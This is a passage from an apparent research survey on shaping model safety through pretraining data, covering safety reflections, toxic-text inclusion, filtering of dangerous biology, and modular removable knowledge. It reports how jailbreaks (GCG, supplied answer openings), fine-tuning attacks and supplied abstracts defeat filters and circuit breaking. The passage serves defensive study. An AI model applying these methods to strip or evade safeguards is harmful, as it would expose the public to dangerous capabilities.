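The team later trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and gave some of them the same reflections only at the end. This removes the difference in amount that complicates Sam and colleagues' results. The models with reflections from the start took fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and their advantage grew with scale. This is some of the best evidence for starting early, but it concerns how a model weighs values. The case is weaker when the aim is to resist jailbreaks.

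### Unsafe answers from safe facts

All this work on cleaning and rewriting assumes that unsafe behaviour comes from unsafe text. *Beyond Safe Data* (ICML 2026) argues that a model can also combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful.

To test this, the researchers built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. Stating that "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but the reverse, telling someone who wants to cause heart failure that drug B will do it, counts as harmful. The researchers pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, then taught them to refuse the harmful questions.

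One model's pretraining data contained no harmful sentences. The data still included the warnings about side effects, along with many harmless facts stated in both directions (drug A lowers blood pressure, and blood pressure can be lowered with drug A). This was apparently enough for the model to learn to reverse facts, and then to reverse the warnings. The table shows how often models gave a correct harmful answer under two kinds of attack.

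| Pretraining data | Opening of the answer supplied | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, with safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With reflections, accuracy was 75.0%.

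The experiment shows that a model trained on safe data can in principle still produce harmful answers, but not how often this would happen in practice. Every harmful answer in the experiment's world is a permitted fact reversed. Working out a laboratory protocol from harmless biology would be much harder for a model.

### Safety reflections throughout pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes a remedy, Safety Reflection Pretraining. The method splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category such as violence for unsafe ones. The label is inserted into the text right after the segment. An end-of-document token follows each "Unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there.

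Conditional training puts its label before a segment, and Maini and colleagues insert their labels at random positions. A reflection always follows the text it assesses, so the model learns to check what it has just written. It can then stop harmful output without a special search like SafeBeam.

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The researchers added reflections in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, both, or neither, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of the two stages. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that the models complied with.

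| Reflections in | Opening supplied | GCG, first test set | GCG, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reflections in pretraining alone did not help after ordinary fine-tuning, and on one test they seem to have made the model worse. They helped only when fine-tuning also included reflections, in which case they cut the remaining failures by 40% to 80%. This is partly because the model recognised more unsafe responses (91%, compared with 80% for the model with reflections only in fine-tuning), though it also raised a few more false alarms.

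The combination worked best at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models with reflections only in fine-tuning quickly got better at judging safety as their size increased. The researchers suggest that adding reflections to a later part of pretraining might be enough for larger models, which would also be cheaper.

The method also remained largely effective after later fine-tuning, under favourable conditions. The researchers assumed that a company sells fine-tuning as a service, mixes about 30 examples from the model's original fine-tuning data into each customer's data, and makes every response begin with a reflection. The attack success rate was zero after training on GSM8K and 7% after training on harmful examples. Reflections learned only in fine-tuning also survived training on GSM8K, but training on harmful examples soon erased them.

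With an open-weight model, nobody can enforce those two measures. Without them, the rates rose to 20.75% after GSM8K and 79.5% after harmful training. The second figure is no better than the results for SafeLM and the ordinary model, which had both passed 75% even with some of their original fine-tuning data mixed in.

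## Toxic text in pretraining as a help to later fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues suspected that filtering alone had made their model slightly less safe because it never learned how to respond to unsafe text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this idea much further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding raw posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to the pretraining data. The resulting models wrote more toxic text at first but were easier to detoxify.

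### What toxicity filters cost

Earlier work had suggested that a model needs some toxic text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. Before training, the team removed documents that got high scores from Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments to detect language rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.

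This did make the model less toxic. The researchers drew 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. For toxic prompts, the rate fell from 87% to 41%. But the model also became much worse at predicting toxic text. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, compared with 7% on the least toxic. A toxicity classifier built on the model's activations also got a little worse. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

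The filter also raised the loss more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from other detoxification methods. They blame accidental patterns in toxicity datasets, which can make the mere mention of a minority a sign of abuse.

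Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the trade-off more directly. They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on data filtered at different thresholds, then fine-tuned each to recognise toxic text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. A model trained with an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, was the best at recognising toxic text on every dataset.

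Filtering also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the text and lowered average performance by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data could explain this, but the inverse filter raised performance by 1.7% despite removing 8% of the data, so quantity is probably not the only cause. They advised developers to prioritise the model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, since later methods can curb what it writes.

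### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on how networks store concepts. A network has to represent far more concepts, or features, than its activations have dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

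$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a vector of length 1, so a feature's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with one of them. Three features spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move until they are 20° apart, the third can be nearly at right angles to both. Its entanglement then falls to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94.

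Entanglement matters when a developer tries to suppress a feature. Suppose a method shifts the activations h by a distance α away from the toxicity direction. The strength of any other feature j then changes too:

$$(h - \alpha v_{\text{tox}}) \cdot v_j = h \cdot v_j - \alpha\,(v_{\text{tox}} \cdot v_j)$$

Pushing toxicity down by 10 units also pushes the other feature down by 8 if their overlap is 0.8, but by only 2 if it is 0.2. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on very clean text has a poorly separated concept of toxicity, so suppressing it damages other things.

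They tested the first half of this idea on tiny transformers with only four dimensions in their activations. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which steps through the same four symbols in its own fixed order. One might run A, B, C, D and back to A, and another A, C, B, D. Each chain can produce four distinct sequences, depending on where it starts, and each sequence counts as a feature. The model therefore has to fit N = 12 features into M = 4 dimensions. However it arranges them, the largest overlap can't be smaller than

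$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

The researchers made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten models on each mixture. When the chain was rarest, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it became more common, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

This supports the claim that a network represents rare concepts less clearly than common ones. It doesn't show that a concept keeps getting clearer once it is as common as the others, and a four-dimensional model is very different from a language model.

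### Adding 4chan to the pretraining data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an older and smaller relative of Olmo 3. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0% to 25% of the mixture, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

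The added posts did little harm to general ability. The average over eight benchmarks was 51% or 52% whatever share of the training data they made up. The models also got steadily better at judging whether a text was toxic as that share rose.

The researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, to separate toxic from harmless statements. The statements came from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. But the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads matter for the steering method the researchers used next.

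The probes don't quite confirm the proposed mechanism, because they measure how well activations separate toxic text from harmless text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other features (entanglement). Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy models.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads as the model generates text, without changing its weights. The shifts follow directions that the probes associate with less toxic text. Li and colleagues tried three steering strengths and scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. Their second test, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of unfinished web text chosen to provoke toxic continuations. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where an increase indicates damage to the model's general ability.

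| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

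On ToxiGen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model. Weak steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.03, while strong steering raised the clean model's by 0.28. The 4chan model's advantage was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. With toxicity reduced to about 20, it had a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the clean model. At a toxicity of about 14, their losses were nearly equal.

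The last row also fits poorly with the disentanglement argument. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 4chan model, the same steering should do less damage, but strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61, about twice as much as in the clean model. The same setting may push one model harder than the other. Either way, the 4chan model has the better trade-off because it needs less steering, and the experiment doesn't establish why it needs less.

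The benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan. With larger shares, the steered models were more toxic, but still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general rule, and recommend that developers find the best share by experiment.

They also compared their approach with two existing methods that, much like Korbak and colleagues' conditional training, label each sentence in the pretraining data with its toxicity. These methods reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity further on both tests, with a lower loss.

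### Fine-tuning the same models

Steering works only while it is active. To test whether toxic pretraining data also helps methods that change the weights, Li and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation to the models, using general instruction and preference data. The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen, with RealToxicityPrompts scores in brackets.

| Share of 4chan | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
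|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 (28.0) | 38.9 (29.7) |
| 5% | 38.4 (26.2) | 33.9 (19.9) |
| 10% | 37.6 (25.8) | 27.5 (13.0) |
| 15% | 37.5 (25.8) | 26.9 (13.2) |
| 20% | 38.2 (26.4) | 29.3 (16.0) |

Supervised fine-tuning gained very little from the 4chan data. Preference optimisation gained a lot, and the loss hardly changed. In both cases the benefit peaked at 10% to 15% 4chan data. The difference may be related to how preference tuning bypasses a network's toxic components without removing them. Lee, Bai and colleagues had found this in GPT-2, and Li and colleagues cite it as an inspiration. They reason that if later training can't remove the concept of toxicity, a developer might as well make it easy to find.

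The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Li and colleagues attacked the models with GCG on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both the clean model and the one trained with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be chance.

They also did not test whether the gains survive further fine-tuning. This is a serious gap for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the steered version can switch the steering off and be left with a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

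### Larger models and later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with raw toxic text in a larger model. The result is hard to predict because it's unclear from the argument whether the share of toxic text matters or the amount. The best mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. Welbl and colleagues cite figures that about 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic. If the same share of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for the smaller Olmo 3 were toxic, that model would be trained on some 35 billion tokens of toxic text without anyone adding any. If the amount matters, large models may already get enough toxic text, and the practical lesson would be to filter less rather than to add 4chan.

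Two studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those they compared, which they regard as consistent with Li and colleagues' result. But the other models in Sam and colleagues' study learned about harm from rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text, so the finding supports teaching a model to recognise harm but doesn't show that it needs raw toxic text. In a looser parallel, Tice and colleagues found that a model pretrained on extra stories about misbehaving AI improved in post-training.

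### Recognising an insult and knowing a recipe

O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between precise facts and a tendency to be abusive matters here. A model can produce abuse after seeing very little of it, so it needs some concept of toxicity to detect abuse in its own output. But it can't supply a recipe for a nerve agent that it never learned, whether or not it classifies the request as dangerous. Adding such recipes to the pretraining data would create the ability that the developer wants to prevent, and later training could bring it out. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result applies beyond toxicity.

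A developer might still worry that a model without dangerous knowledge would be harder to control, since it might not know what to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models, some of which had trained on data without medical text, to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones.

The outcome depended on the filtering method. One method replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. The resulting model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Another method removed whole medical documents. That model learned to tell medical questions from ordinary ones badly, and refused both almost equally often.

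Rathi and Radford argue that the success of token filtering doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, their model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A toxicity filter can't create that contrast, because the same words still appear in harmless sentences in the training data.

The explanation also implies a limit on what filtered models can learn to refuse. When checked with linear probes, the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to answer questions in one specialty and refuse them in another.

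Knowledge of real dangers is also harder to separate from useful knowledge than medical knowledge is from everything else. In the invented medical world of *Beyond Safe Data*, removing every mention of a dangerous effect also made models much worse at answering safe questions. The case for filtering out dangerous facts therefore depends less on whether the model can still recognise the subject than on whether a filter can remove the knowledge without removing too much else. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filter could do this in biology.

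## Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest mostly from scientific papers, Wikipedia and instructions. One model trained on all of the data. For the others, the researchers first removed text related to biological threats, then repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model got the same number of tokens. They did no post-training, so these are base models.

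The researchers targeted what they call proxy knowledge. This is advanced biology that is fairly harmless in itself but needed to build a biological weapon, such as how scientists modify viruses in the laboratory. WMDP-Bio tests for it in six areas. Using a proxy let the team publish its methods, but the experiment tested the removal of advanced virology, so a filter for dangerous instructions might work better or worse.

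### A keyword list and a classifier

The WMDP-Bio team had also collected 24,453 scientific papers related to the exam and 66,360 papers on general biology. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the exam-related papers, then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. Terms made the final list only if at least 40% of their occurrences were in exam-related papers. The list has 6,178 terms, from "phlebovirus" to the much broader "bioinformatics".

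O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the filter with three documents. The first describes Albert Camus as a French-Algerian philosopher and contains no listed terms, so it stays in the training data without further checks, as more than 90% of documents did. The second, a reminder to cover your cough so that pathogens don't spread, goes to the classifier, which keeps it. The third, a text on the steps needed to create a pathogen, also goes to the classifier, which removes it.

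The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads long documents in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, an estimated risk of about 1%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents, but the main tests don't include the model trained on that data.

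The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter works the same way as the strong filter in pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even the most thorough use of the classifier added less than 1% to training compute.

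Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged should have been flagged. Mentions of COVID-19 caused many of the errors. The weak filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. It also removed a programmers' discussion of how to protect code from reverse engineering, for no obvious reason.

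### A test that is harder to pass by guessing

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four possible answers to each question but not the question itself. The models still picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In one question, about an enzyme that influenza viruses use to copy themselves, the right answer is the longest of the four and the only one that mentions copying an RNA genome.

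Such shortcuts could let a filtered model keep a fairly high score, which would make the filter look less effective than it was. All three models got 405 questions right without seeing them, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions, leaving 868 for a "robust" multiple-choice test.

They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. It reads the question q, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each possible answer a:

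$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the answer's length |a| keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they multiply fewer probabilities. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those where one option is "both A and D", and kept 1,076.

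The table gives the results for three filtered models. General ability is the average of four standard benchmarks.

| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the fill-in test but scored well above chance (25%) on multiple choice, where filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage. The remaining half may be partly real knowledge and partly shortcuts that the robust test failed to exclude.

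The small gains in general ability probably don't mean much. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and scores on it vary a lot. They rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The researchers did this to check whether filtering had removed so many exam-like texts that the model scored badly because it was unfamiliar with the test format. The fine-tuning raised the biology scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by the same two points, so the filtered model's low score does seem to come from a lack of biology knowledge.

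### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. They chose it because it was the most tamper-resistant existing method in an earlier benchmark. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge.

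The two approaches worked about equally well overall on plain questions, and neither reduced general ability much. Their results differed more clearly under the attacks.

| Test | More effective defence |
|---|---|
| Plain multiple choice | Circuit breaking |
| Plain fill-in | Filtering |
| 16 worked examples in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| GCG | Filtering, on average |
| Altered activations, multiple choice | Circuit breaking with adversarial training |
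| Altered activations, fill-in | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Filtering |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Circuit breaking |

For the tests with altered activations, the researchers searched for a single change to the model's internal values that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly. The change worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models better at guessing on multiple-choice tests but taught them no biology. That would also fit the other results in the table, because a filtered model can still read the options and rule some out, while circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of the whole subject, including any guesswork.

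Filtering and circuit breaking work at different stages, so a developer can use both. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much more resistant to attacks that used worked examples or altered activations, while its results on the other tests stayed about the same.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers that supplied the keywords. This test is demanding because the exam questions came from papers like these. The attack made two passes through the papers, for just over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers ran it four times, twice changing all of the model's weights and twice training only small add-on matrices.

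Circuit breaking failed early in this training, and the model's score returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models also improved but still scored lower than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered model's score, so the filtered models qualified even though they had learned some of the biology. The researchers don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

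When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text instead, the filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. An attacker can therefore remove circuit breaking without any biology data, and a customer could remove it by accident.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps, while the longest that O'Brien and colleagues found in ten earlier studies of dual-use biology ran for 3,000. Deeb and Roger needed only 1,570 to recover most of the facts their models had supposedly unlearned. But 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle in itself because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

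O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. Making the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000, and texts on real weapons would be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. This seems plausible, but the $200,000 is limited evidence for it. Some of the money must have paid for writing exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort of building such a dataset relates to its usefulness in an attack.

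A developer may be able to go further by using the text that a filter would throw away. *DETER* (2026) treated medicine as the unwanted subject and suppressed it during pretraining, which made the knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning than filtering alone did.

### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information it never learned if someone provides it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They tested the models twice, once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

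The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract, which is the clearest case for combining the two methods. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers and then supplied the abstracts. The fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts made up for what the filter had removed.

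This combined attack is plausible because many models can now search the web. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried something similar on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before release. The researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing, and trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. The results still contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Even after this training, it did worse on three of the four main biology tests than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The researchers also concluded that gpt-oss added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

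O'Brien and colleagues (2025) played down the danger of search tools, reasoning that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it, so the model would add little. O'Brien (2026), the study's joint first author, has since rejected this argument in a LessWrong post and blames it on thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. Programmers still get a great deal of help from AI coding agents, and someone with a stack of biology papers could get similar help from a model. O'Brien now worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering, and argues that developers of open-weight models need a way to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous biology, as well as from learning it. Circuit breaking is an attempt at this, but so far it doesn't survive fine-tuning.

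### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether training a model on false virology makes it even harder to retrain than filtering virology out. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the exam-related papers in two ways. One version replaced numbers, names and technical terms with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. A sample text describes anthrax as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The researchers added these documents to the midtraining data of models already trained with the strong filter.

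Training on false documents didn't work. On multiple-choice tests, the models were slightly slower to learn from the fine-tuning attack, but on the other tests the false documents gave no benefit and often raised the biology scores. The higher scores surprised the researchers, because false documents can't teach correct facts. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess.

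The way Claude wrote the documents may also have been part of the problem. Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs quite successfully using 40,000 documents per claim, all set in the same imaginary world. Here, Claude corrupted each paper separately, so two papers on the same virus could contradict each other and leave the model with no consistent claim to learn. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect this and say future attempts would need more carefully designed documents.

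### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers published results on their own filters in August 2025, the same month as O'Brien and colleagues. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways to find this text, from using a list of suspicious names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set of documents written by language models, but it was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

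The researchers then tried the small classifier with Sonnet as a second check. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. A likely reason is that real web pages differ from the model-written documents in the test set. Judging a filter only by its accuracy on labelled examples, without training a model on the filtered data, can therefore be misleading. The team ended up using the small classifier alone.

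In a model that they describe only as medium-sized, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction, measured against the 25% that guessing would give:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

By the same measure, the weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues achieved a reduction of about 50% on their robust multiple-choice test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and models were different. Anthropic's unfiltered model also contained little of this knowledge to remove. Filtering lowered its score by only 2.9 points, though that is well outside the margin of error of 0.4.

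Anthropic's filter was also meant to be more selective. Chen, Tucker and colleagues set its threshold at a point where they saw no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, which a filter that was too broad would be most likely to harm. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge lost to filtering.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. The company reused an earlier filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. They first trained both models to stop refusing. The two had similar general ability, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cuts had worked, but it was no worse than o4-mini.

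This is weak evidence against filtering in general. Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, since a fact in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affect biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that how well filtering works may depend on the details of how a developer does it. They add that companies seldom publish enough of those details, such as how much data they removed, for anyone to compare results.

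### Which harms filtering suits

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for dispositions, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues make a narrower claim in a later paper. Filtering seems to build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but it hasn't done so for simple dispositions or for niche scientific topics, as some work on models of biological sequences shows. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful skills are closely entwined, as in cybersecurity.

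A reader of O'Brien's posts on LessWrong argued that a model that has never read about bombs might still work out how to build one if asked for a small device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The only sure way to prevent this would be to remove most of physics and chemistry from the training data, or to take away the model's ability to reason. *Beyond Safe Data* showed a very simple version of this kind of inference in an invented medical world, where models reversed harmless facts to get harmful ones.

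The biology experiment can't settle whether filtering would work on more capable models. Its models were weak even for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio exam, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, and both are far less capable than current frontier models. The exam also mostly tests facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. A much more capable model might need fewer of those facts, or find them with a search tool.

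It's also unclear whether larger models need stricter filters. Casper and colleagues suggest they might, because a model that learns more from each document can learn more from the few that a filter misses. The best evidence so far suggests the opposite, but it covers only fairly small models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered virology out of the training data for models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size, and the less of that gap fine-tuning closed. However, the larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller ones.

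### Researchers who need the removed knowledge

Filtering out dual-use knowledge also makes the model worse for people with legitimate uses for it. Vaccine developers need to know how viruses spread between hosts and evade the immune system, and the blocked terms cover a good deal of ordinary virology. The damage is hard to reverse for the same reason that the filter is hard for attackers to undo.

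O'Brien and colleagues reply that a company can make use of the supplied-text weakness if it keeps its model's weights private. It could train one filtered model for everyone, store the removed papers in a database, and let the model search that database only for trusted users. The open-book test suggests that this would restore most of the lost performance on factual questions. It probably wouldn't restore everything, because looking up each fact separately is less useful than having absorbed the whole field.

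Rathi and Radford propose keeping two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model on the missing material rather than starting from scratch. They expect this extra training to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker.

Roland and colleagues, mostly at the company AE Studio and collaborating with Anthropic, put the sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a single model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely. Most of the virology knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the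 developer can keep for a biosecurity laboratory and delete for everyone else.

The test used a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's module removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering did, and resisted adversarial fine-tuning about as well. When an unlearning method was applied after training instead, adversarial fine-tuning recovered almost all of the knowledge. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need 16 runs.

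GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, filtering missed the unlabelled virology, and the model learned it. With GRAM, they kept all the modules active on unlabelled text, and the virology module still absorbed much of the virology.

Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant. The method also does little for legitimate users of open-weight models. If a developer publishes the weights without the virology module, a vaccine researcher who downloads them would have to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which would be as hard for the researcher as for an attacker.

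## Filtering viral proteins and cyberattack material

In O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. Filtering protected much less in two cases from October 2026, one involving small models of proteins and the other a language model with about 3 trillion parameters.

### What a protein model predicts

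A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each kind. A protein language model learns from these strings much as an ordinary language model learns from text. ESM-2, a widely used open family, sees a whole chain with some of its letters hidden and predicts the missing ones. Its loss on a protein x is

$$c_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x^{(i)})$$

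where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the chain with position i hidden and A is the set of positions tested. Which letters fit depends on how the protein folds and what it does, so a model that predicts them well is useful to biologists. It might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

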